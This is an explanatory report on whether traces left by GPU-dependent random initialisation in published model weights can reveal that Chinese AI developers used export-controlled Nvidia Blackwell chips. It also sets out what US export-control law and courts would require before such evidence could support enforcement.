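# Verifying which chips AI developers use: can hardware signatures in published models support export-control enforcement?

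## Chips, model weights and the enforcement problem

Companies train large AI models on specialised chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful of these chips to China. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which reports that the publicly downloadable files of six models from four Chinese companies contain numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those chips need a US licence for export to China. US officials and journalists had already accused two of the companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using them, but had not published technical evidence. Because DePue worked only from these files, his work gave practical importance to two questions that had been fairly theoretical: can an outsider tell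 from a finished model which chips its developer used, and would that help to enforce the law?

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games. In training, the chip runs text through the model, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, calculates how much each number inside the model contributed to the error, and adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats these steps over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In inference, also called serving, the chip only runs text through the model to answer users, without changing the model's numbers.

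Training a model is a much larger workload than using it to answer questions. Unemployment Labs estimates training work with a common rule of thumb, which counts six arithmetic operations per token for each number in the model used to process it. A model with seven billion such numbers therefore needs about 42 billion operations per token of training text, against roughly 14 billion per token when it answers a question. Developers link thousands of chips together to finish a training run in a few months. DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048 to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. Serving one copy of a model takes far fewer chips, and they can be of a different make from those used in training.

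Nvidia divides its chips into units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. According to *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), each SM schedules and executes its own share of the instructions, so a chip with more SMs can do more work at once. The full H100 design has 144 SMs, but the version for large servers has 132, each with 128 basic arithmetic cores, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. Chipmakers commonly disable some units so that they can sell chips with small defects. The number of working SMs is therefore partly a commercial decision, and it is the same for every chip of a given product.

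The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, along with the H200, which has more memory, and the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The next generation is Blackwell. Its data-centre chips are the B200 and B300, and the GB200 and GB300, which combine the GPU with an Nvidia general-purpose processor. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes the B200 as two pieces of silicon that software treats as one device, with 148 SMs and 192 gigabytes of memory. In the paper's tests, the B200 trained a small language model 1.55 times as fast as an H200. Blackwell matters to export policy because of that speed. The SM count is the useful fact for identifying a chip afterwards. It is 132 for the server versions of these Hopper chips, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

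### Weights, starting values and seeds

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by w. Its one training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6, so the correct weight is 3. If w starts at 0.1, the model predicts 0.2, which is too low, and a training step might raise w to 1.26. A second, similar step raises it to 1.956, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Large language models learn on the same principle, but with billions of weights. Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards, has about seven billion, which take up roughly 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

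A developer that releases an open-weight model posts the model's weights for anyone to download, often on the platform Hugging Face. Other people can then run the model on their own machines and inspect any individual weight. The release usually leaves out the training data and the records of the training run. A company that keeps its weights closed lets the public send questions to a service and returns only the answers. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how open-weight models became central to China's AI industry after 2022, which is why a test on weights can be applied to so many Chinese models.

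Initialisation gives the weights their starting values before training, usually small pseudorandom numbers. If the values were identical, weights that play the same role in the model would receive the same adjustment at every step and never differ. Training then changes the weights, but does not always erase the effect of their starting values. In the toy model, starting w at 0.2 instead of 0.1 would give 1.992 after two steps instead of 1.956, so 36 per cent of the original difference remains. In a real model, some weights barely change, such as those reserved for words that never appear in the training text. *SeedPrints*, a paper on tracing which model descends from which, likewise treats the biases that come from random initialisation as a lasting identifier, present before training starts.

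Pseudorandom numbers look random but come from a fixed recipe, called a pseudorandom number generator. A very simple generator multiplies the previous number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. If it starts from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10; if it starts from 12, it produces 15, 14, 9, 0, 3. The starting number is called the seed. Anyone who knows the recipe and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence, and programmers rely on this to repeat experiments. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, set the seed to 42 before training a small model, once each for the Python programming language, the machine-learning library PyTorch and the GPU.

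Thomas had found in another project that fixing the seeds in this way was not enough, because two types of GPU can end up with different weights even with the same seed and the same order of training data. One cause is how a GPU divides the work of initialisation. It fills a large block of weights using many parallel threads, each of which draws its own series of numbers from the seed. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, cites DePue's figure of 2,048 threads per SM for large blocks, so an H100 with 132 SMs uses 270,336 threads and a B200 uses 303,104. The two chips draw the same numbers from the same seed but put most of them in different places. DePue looked for traces of this arrangement in the finished weights.

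### Why officials lose sight of a chip

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has tightened them in stages to keep companies headquartered in China from obtaining the computing power they need to develop and run the most advanced models, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. BIS has limited knowledge of where chips go after export. American firms design most of the chips but manufacture them abroad, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this chain in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). He added that BIS looks for diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence,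 industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections overseas. None of these methods tracks a chip continuously. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) concluded that officials had no reliable way to know who holds a chip after export. It cites a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

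Nobody knows how many advanced chips have been smuggled into China. Indictments and press investigations have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and Tavenner reports one estimate of over 450,000 chips in total for 2024 and 2025. Such estimates extrapolate from the cases investigators have caught, so they depend heavily on a guess about the share that remains hidden. Feldgoise gives 50 per cent and 90 per cent as examples of what that share could be.

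All of these methods try to follow chips forward from the shipment. A chip's trace in a published model would let an investigator work back from the model to the chip, even if the shipment's paperwork looked in order.

### Public and cooperative evidence

A public artefact here means anything an outsider can obtain and examine without special help from the developer or the owner of the chips. Examples include published weights, answers from a public AI service, developers' technical reports and code, and government procurement records. Slight differences in how chips round and add numbers can show in the service's answers.

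Public information about which chips trained a model is patchy. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of the training chips in the descriptions, code or papers of more than 40 per cent of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. When a developer does name its hardware, readers have only its word for it, and a developer with restricted chips has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Job advertisements sometimes reveal more than a technical report would. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes one in which Zhipu boasts of having trained an image model entirely on domestic chips.

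Buyers' procurement records can be very specific. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese government records for *Covert Compute* (2026) and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS thinks this count almost certainly understates the flow because it includes only chips that the documents explicitly mention. But 56 chips would not be enough to train a leading model, and a purchase record does not show how the buyer used the chips.

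Cooperative evidence requires the developer or the chip's owner to consent or be legally compelled. A developer could hand over its training data, code and intermediate copies of the weights so that an auditor could rerun parts of the training and compare the results. An owner could let inspectors check serial numbers, or share telemetry, such as the power draw and memory traffic that chips and data centres record. A chip could also reply to signals from trusted servers, and the time each reply takes would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote in mid-November that negotiations were under way to include the bill in the annual defence bill.

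Tests on published weights are more independent than inspections and chip records, but their reach is more limited. Anyone can repeat such a test, including the developer and its rivals, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. But a developer that knows about the test can stop publishing weights or create the starting values on another machine. Inspectors and chip records can supply information that no weight file contains, such as an address or a customer's name, but they depend on people who may have a lot to lose by answering honestly. The Malaysian smuggler shows how an inspection can go wrong.

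### Four claims to keep apart

Discussion of restricted chips often runs together four claims, which need different evidence:

- The developer used a certain type of chip.
- That type of chip did the training.
- The chips stood in a certain place, or a certain company controlled them.
- Somebody broke the law.

A pattern in a model's starting weights is most directly evidence of which chips were used. If Blackwell hardware generated the starting weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, then Moonshot, or someone working for it, had access to at least some Blackwell hardware. The pattern would not show how much, because initialisation is a tiny part of the work of building a model.

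Inferring that a model was trained on Blackwell chips because it was initialised on them requires an assumption about how developers behave. Developers would naturally initialise a model on the cluster that is about to train it, so Unemployment Labs treats the pattern as support for training on Blackwell, but not as proof. In its list of findings, however, it says more loosely that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained". Owen notes that the news site TechCrunch went further and reported training on the restricted chips as a fact. But a developer can initialise a model on one system and train it on another, or on a mixture. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. If those reports are right, a Blackwell pattern in V4's starting weights would be accurate but would not reveal the use of Huawei chips.

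A model's weights do not show where its chips were or who controlled them. The same software on the same type of chip would produce the same starting values in Malaysia as in Hangzhou. Even a known location would not establish who controlled the chips, because a Chinese company can rent chips over the internet from a foreign owner's data centre. Unemployment Labs mentions a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into a Malaysian site for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Evidence of location or control has to come from leases, shipping documents, network records or a site visit.

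Whether anyone broke the law depends on the rules in force at the time, whether a licence existed and what the parties to the transaction knew. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a licence, and Unemployment Labs knows of no report that BIS has granted one. The law on renting them abroad is less clear. BIS's new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely took effect only on 19 November 2026, after all six models had come out, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about earlier arrangements contestable. A developer could therefore have trained on Blackwell without breaking the law. Conversely, a smuggler who ships restricted chips to China without a licence has broken the law even if nobody ever uses them, and no test on a model's weights would detect that.

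## What an export-control case has to prove

US export law regulates who sends which item to whom, for what purpose and with whose permission. It does not generally regulate training an AI model in itself. An official who has evidence about a model therefore has to connect that evidence to a shipment or transfer that needed a licence. How hard that is depends on the chip, the country and the date, because BIS changed or clarified important parts of the rules three times in 2026.

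### The rules in December 2026

BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's published figures, an H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of about 36,000. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. This covers every Hopper and Blackwell chip named so far, though the chance of getting a licence differs between the two generations.

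Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse license applications for all of these chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and less advanced chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The B200 exceeds both limits. The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

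The government also takes a share of the money. The law firm Pillsbury traces the policy to President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the American laboratory partly so that the United States can collect the fee as a tariff. The paper cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. Actual sales may be much lower. The Straits Times wrote in November 2026 that the American conditions had complicated approvals and that Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy.

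Under these terms, a Hopper trace in a model is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a Chinese developer might have bought H800s before BIS restricted them in 2023 or received H200s under a licence. Both chips have 132 SMs. Blackwell chips inside China have no comparable lawful explanation unless BIS has granted an unreported licence.

A buyer's nationality matters as well as its location. Since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is. Selling to a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba therefore requires a licence, just as selling to Alibaba in Hangzhou does. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this headquarters requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump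 administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, which left it unclear whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the headquarters requirement still applied.

That answer came after a year of doubt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that officials worried Chinese companies had legally bought Blackwell servers through subsidiaries during this period. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that the gap had let through hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. A BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) maintained that the requirement had been in place since 2023. The text of the regulations supports BIS, since nobody had repealed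 the requirement. But an exporter that sold to a subsidiary in late 2025, for example, could argue that the agency's own announcement had misled it, and that argument would be strongest against a criminal charge.

BIS still presumes that it will refuse overseas subsidiaries a licence, even for an H200. As a result, a Chinese company may have a better chance of importing H200s into China than of buying them for its data centre in Singapore.

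### The elements of a violation

An investigator first has to show that the chip was of a type that needed a licence, and this is where a trace in a model's weights is most useful. The trace doesn't have to distinguish a B200 from a B300, because both are far above the limit. US jurisdiction is rarely in doubt, since the rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. However, a formal charge normally concerns particular shipments, with dates, quantities and parties, and weights contain none of those details.

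The next element to prove is the destination or the end user, and either can be enough. If a shipment of B200s went to Shenzhen, the buyer's nationality hardly matters. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary would have needed a licence even if the chips are in Malaysia. An investigator who can prove who bought the chips may therefore not need to prove where they are now.

In some cases, whether an export is legal also depends on its end use, meaning what the recipient does with the item. A sale to a foreign-owned data centre in a country where it would otherwise need no licence can become illegal because of the customers the data centre will serve, or because the chips will support a military or weapons programme. An unlicensed shipment of Blackwell chips to China, by contrast, is a violation whatever the buyer wants them for. To prove a violation that depends on end use, the investigator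 needs evidence of plans and actual use, such as contracts and customer lists.

The government can easily prove that a shipment had no licence, because BIS can search its own files, but this is hard for anyone else to prove because the law generally keeps licence applications confidential. If BIS had granted a licence for Blackwell chips without announcing it, even an accurate test on a model's weights would detect chips that were shipped lawfully.

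Of the elements of a case, knowledge varies the most. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export to China even if the exporter did not know it needed a licence. Rules about end use generally do require knowledge, which the export regulations define to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids looking at warning signs, so a seller that receives an order for thousands of chips from a month-old company without a data centre cannot protect itself by asking no questions. Each party's knowledge is judged separately, so a server maker may be innocent even if the broker who gave it a false customer name is guilty.

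A developer's use of the chips matters most under General Prohibition Ten, which forbids people to buy, store, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. A Chinese developer that trains a model on chips it knows were smuggled can therefore break this rule even if it had no part in the shipment. The guidance of May 2026 limits this risk for bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules, who did not have to stop using chips they already held "until further notice".

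### Renting chips in Malaysia or Thailand

Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot could have done so without breaking any rule. Suppose a Thai company with no Chinese owner bought 1,000 B200s at the start of 2026 and rented them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. The developer sent in its data and code and received a trained model. Exporting such chips to Thailand did not then require a licence, and the chips never went to China.

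BIS had said that this last step was outside its rules. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. Exporters still faced limits if they knew that the chips would help to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. For an ordinary commercial model, however, renting chips was lawful as long as they had been lawfully purchased. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP shortly before the rules changed. He was right about renting but not about buying, because the parent-company test had applied to purchases for three years.

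The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. (Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".) Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. They also need one to send any advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

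"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 333 B200s or 760 H200s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek disclosed for DeepSeek-V3 add up to about 32 million TPP, so a data centre renting out a cluster of that size would need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies across linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. Splitting a cluster among such sites therefore wouldn't avoid the limit, but a developer might still stay under it by renting a small cluster from each of several unrelated companies. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran warned that a customer might divide a job among ten clusters, so a threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it.

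Even now, the duty to get a licence falls on the exporter, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever transfers the chips. The Chinese tenant has no such duty, although it could be liable for helping someone else break the rule, for instance by hiding its ownership behind a shell company. A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the ones that choose what a shopping site displays. The Thai company in the example would have to apply for a licence by February to keep its Beijing customer, but its earlier rentals would remain difficult to punish.

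The House has passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend BIS's authority to cloud services. Tang and Tran described it in February 2026 as still under consideration in Congress. BIS based the November rule on its power over exports and transfers of chips, and counts a data centre's switch to prohibited customers as a transfer. That approach works less well for chips in Virginia or Texas, which never leave the United States. The bill would still give BIS a clearer basis for regulating foreign customers' access to those chips.

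### How much proof each step needs

The government does not have to prove all of this before it acts. The standard rises with the severity of the step.

| Step | Who decides | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | BIS officials | No fixed level of proof; a credible tip can be enough |
| Adding a firm to the Entity List | A committee of several government departments | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the firm acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so |
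| Administrative penalty | An administrative law judge, then a senior Commerce official | The violation is more likely than not |
| Criminal conviction | A jury in a federal court | Every element, including wilfulness, beyond reasonable doubt |

A credible trace of Blackwell in a model would easily justify an inquiry. BIS could then demand sales and support records from American suppliers, ask foreign governments about particular data centres, and compare the model's release date with known shipments. If the trace were wrong, the inquiry would mainly waste time and cause some inconvenience to the companies questioned.

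The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive specified American goods without a licence, often including all goods controlled by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The committee can list a firm without finding that it broke the law. BIS added Zhipu in January 2025 on the ground that its AI research helped China's military modernisation. A fingerprint could be one of the "specific facts" in such a decision, together with intelligence that the public never sees. Chinese developers already cannot buy Blackwell chips without a licence, so listing one adds little to that restriction. It would instead affect the developer's access to other goods and foreign companies' willingness to do business with it. BIS also adopted a rule in 2025 to extend such restrictions to listed firms' affiliates, then suspended it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls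 for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

To impose an administrative penalty, BIS has to identify a violation and, unless the company settles, persuade a judge that it probably happened. BIS can fine the offender and bar it from dealing in US exports. The maximum fine for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A single shipment of AI servers can be worth many millions of dollars, so the maximum can depend on the transaction's value, which a model's weights do not reveal.

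A criminal conviction carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which in practice means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Messages about false labels or invented customers are much better evidence of that knowledge than anything in a model. A defendant in China may never appear in an American court, so intermediaries with staff or property outside China are more realistic targets.

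### What a court would ask of the method

Before prosecutors could present a weight fingerprint to a jury, the judge would have to decide whether to admit it. Federal courts follow the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which told judges to consider whether a method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. A method need not satisfy every factor. Since December 2023, the federal rules of evidence have also said expressly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

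A fingerprint is unusually easy to test. Researchers can initialise models on different chips, train them, and ask an analyst who does not know the answers to identify the hardware. The trials would need to include difficult cases, such as models initialised on one chip and trained on another, and initialisation code that differs from the usual PyTorch routine. A defence expert can also review the evidence more easily than with many forensic methods, by downloading the same weights and repeating the whole analysis. The prosecution would have to show that its file is the one the developer published, which it can do with a cryptographic checksum.

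The error rate is harder to establish. A result many sigma above chance shows that coincidence is very unlikely, but not how often the whole procedure gives a wrong answer, because an analyst could have a bug in the code or a mistaken idea of how some other chip fills its weights. Measuring that rate requires many trials on models of known origin. If a method produced no false alarms in 50 independent trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 trials without a false alarm.

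Standards would require an analyst to decide in advance which weights to examine, which chips and software versions to compare, and what score counts as a match. Otherwise a critic could say the analyst had kept searching until something matched. General acceptance will take longer, because DePue published in November 2026 and the relevant experts, who work on GPU software and random number generation, have had only weeks to examine the method.

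Daubert also requires expert evidence to fit the question in dispute. An expert on weights could testify that a model's starting values match a chip with 148 SMs, but would have no basis to tell the jury that the chips were in China or that the developer knew about an illegal sale. These requirements apply at trial. Formal rules of evidence do not bind BIS's administrative hearings, where the judge can admit relevant material and decide how much weight to give it, and they do not apply to an inquiry or an Entity List decision.

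### One strong link in a chain

A simple calculation shows why a better fingerprint would not by itself make a strong case. Suppose an investigator is considering whether a developer trained a model on illegally obtained Blackwell chips, and BIS's files contain no licence. The following probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the statements before it are true:

- 0.99 that Blackwell chips created the model's starting weights;
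- 0.90 that Blackwell chips also trained it;
- 0.40 that the chips were in a restricted place or went to a restricted user;
- 0.70 that the responsible party had the knowledge that the law requires.

The probability that all four are true is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70, or about 25 per cent. Raising the first figure to 1 adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. As long as the third figure is 0.40, the total cannot exceed 40 per cent, even if the other three are all 1.

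Suppose the investigator finds an invoice showing that a broker invented a customer in Thailand and sent the servers to Shenzhen. That document might raise both the third and fourth figures to 0.95, which would bring the total to about 80 per cent. The second figure could become irrelevant, because the shipment alone would be a violation.

Courts ask whether the evidence proves each element to the required standard, rather than multiplying probabilities in this way. The case with the 0.40 would therefore fail even in an administrative hearing, because the judge would find it more likely than not that the chips had been somewhere legal.

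## Recovering a chip's trace from published weights

The first step in such a case is to show that Blackwell chips created the model's starting weights, and anyone with the published weights can repeat the calculation. Chips with different numbers of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) place the same pseudorandom numbers in a different order, so an analyst has to work out both the seed and the order from weights that months of training have altered.

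### One stream of numbers for each thread

The simple generator described earlier calculates each number from the one before it, so the obvious way to reach the millionth number is to calculate the 999,999 before it. That would work poorly on a GPU, where hundreds of thousands of threads need numbers at once. On Nvidia chips, PyTorch uses Philox, which John Salmon and colleagues introduced in 2011. Philox takes a position and a key, scrambles them together in ten rounds of multiplication and mixing, and outputs four numbers. The millionth position takes no longer to calculate than the first. *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026) describes this as very practical for parallel work because a program can easily skip ahead.

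The seed supplies the key, and the position is a 128-bit counter. PyTorch's documentation page *Generator* explains that the built-in routines use one half of the counter for the thread's number and the other half for the place in that thread's stream. The streams do not depend on the chip, so under a given seed, the third number in thread 7's stream is the same on an H100 and a B200, and an analyst can calculate it on a laptop.

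Philox outputs whole numbers between 0 and about 4.3 billion, whereas a model needs small fractions scattered around zero. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, describe a common conversion, the Box–Muller transform. It takes two fractions between 0 and 1, u₀ and u₁, and produces a number that follows the bell curve:

z = √(−2 ln u₀) × cos(2πu₁)

If u₀ is 0.5 and u₁ is 0.125, z is about 0.83. The software then multiplies z by a spread the developer chooses, so a spread of 0.02 would give a starting weight of about 0.0167.

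### How the number of SMs changes the order

PyTorch stores weights in arrays, which are blocks of numbers that it fills in one operation. For example, a chip with four threads, A to D, and a chip with five, A to E, might each fill an array of ten weights. A1 is the first number in thread A's stream, A2 the second, and so on.

| Element | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
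| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 |
| Five threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | E2 |

Eight of the ten numbers appear in both rows, but only the first four are in the same place.

In general, elements, threads and draws are all numbered from 0 here. With T threads, element i gets its value from thread i mod T (the remainder after dividing i by T). The value is draw number floor(i/T) in that thread's stream, where floor means rounding down to a whole number.

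Anyone can check this rule, and the size of T, against PyTorch's source code. Gemfury's *DistributionTemplates.h* is a copy of the relevant file from PyTorch 1.8.0 on a site that hosts software packages. The code groups threads into blocks of 256. It starts enough blocks to give every element its own thread, but no more than the chip can hold at once, which is the number of SMs multiplied by the number of blocks that fit on each. The Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips allow 2,048 threads per SM, or eight blocks. For a large array, therefore:

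T = number of SMs × 2,048

Each thread draws four random numbers at a time, places them T elements apart, then repeats the pattern starting 4T elements further on. On an H100 with 132 SMs, thread 0 fills elements 0, 270,336, 540,672 and 811,008, then continues at 1,081,344, as the rule predicts. PyTorch 1.8.0 dates from 2021, but the current documentation still describes one stream per thread.

Element 305,000 of a large array shows the difference between the three layouts:

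| Chips | SMs | Threads (T) | Thread that fills element 305,000 | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 34,664 | Second |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 1,896 | Second |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 305,000 | First |

(SXM is the version of the H100 for large servers.) On the 132-SM chips, the threads cover 270,336 elements on the first pass, so element 305,000 is 34,664 elements into the second. The 152-SM chips have enough threads to reach element 305,000 on the first pass.

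Small arrays carry no such trace. An array of 512 by 512 weights has 262,144 elements, which is fewer than the threads on any of these chips, so every element gets the first draw of its own thread whichever chip fills the array. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million elements. The first 270,336 of them, or 1.6 per cent, are the same on an H100 and a B200, and the rest all get different draws on the two chips.

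The source code also points to an indirect trace. After filling an array, PyTorch moves forward in all the streams so that the next array will not reuse the same numbers. It moves further on a chip with fewer threads, because each thread has filled more of the array. An array of 100 million weights moves the streams forward by 372 places on 132 SMs, 332 on 148 and 324 on 152. A small array that PyTorch fills next would therefore start from a different place on each type of chip. This helps an analyst who knows the order in which the developer created the arrays, but makes the analysis harder for one who has to guess the order. PyTorch also splits arrays that are too large for its 32-bit indexing and applies the rule separately to each piece, which complicates the analysis further.

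### What training leaves behind

The weights reserved for unused words sit in the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. When a token appears in the training text, training adjusts its row. Developers often reserve rows for tokens they may need later, or add spare rows to bring the table to a convenient size. If a token never appears, its row in the input table receives no correction from the text. Training may still shrink all the weights slightly at each step, a common technique called weight decay. For example, halving 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03 gives 0.01, −0.005 and 0.015, which are in the same proportions.

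These rows can be preserved exactly. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports DePue's finding that 445 of 469 rows selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched regenerated starting values bit for bit, so no statistical argument is needed to show that the matching rows survived.

The position of the spare rows in the table also matters. In a table with 4,096 weights per row, the first 66 rows are the same in all three layouts. The next eight differ between the Hopper and Blackwell chips, and from the 75th row on, all three layouts differ. Spare rows usually come at the end of a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, well past the 75th row.

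Most other weights move far from their starting values but may still keep some connection to them. A trained weight is roughly the sum of what remains of its starting value and what training has added. If the added part typically varies a hundred times as much as the remaining part, the correlation between starting and final weights will be about 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. That is too weak to see by looking at individual weights. Owen quotes Unemployment Labs as calling the relationship "weak but measurable".

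Research on tracing models independently supports this idea, although it examines models' predictions rather than their weights directly. *SeedPrints* tracks weak preferences for some tokens over others, which the seed determines. The method could detect these preferences throughout training and tell apart models that differed only in their seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that the same approach works even after extensive training and substantial changes in the data. Neither paper tries to identify a chip, but both make it less surprising that starting values leave a trace in the trained model, which was probably the least intuitive part of DePue's argument.

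A longer training run, a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay would generally leave less of a model's starting values, so the amount that remains must vary between models. The vocabulary table may also preserve its starting values much better than the parts of the model that process every token, so an analyst would want to try several arrays before concluding that a model has no readable trace.

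### From a weak correlation to strong evidence

For starting values x and published weights w, both averaging about zero, the correlation is:

r = Σxw / √(Σx² × Σw²)

Here Σ means the sum over all the weights compared. For example, if training changes four starting values from 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.4 to 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.6, the correlation is about 0.88. If the analyst guesses the wrong layout and orders the starting values as −0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the correlation falls to −0.16. Multiplying all the starting values by the same positive number would change neither result. The analyst can therefore ignore weight decay of the simple kind described above, and doesn't need to know the exact spread the developer chose.

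Four weights prove nothing, of course. With a wrong seed, the correlation over n weights would still differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√n. Dividing the observed correlation by that amount gives its distance above chance in sigma:

z ≈ r × √n

A faint correlation can therefore become overwhelming evidence if there are enough weights to compare.

| Weights compared | Correlation | Approximate sigma |
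|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 million | 0.01 | 20 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| 4,096 (one nearly intact row) | 0.99 | 63 |

The formula shows why the billions of weights in a modern model help the analyst, and why a single spare row can help as much as tens of millions of ordinary weights.

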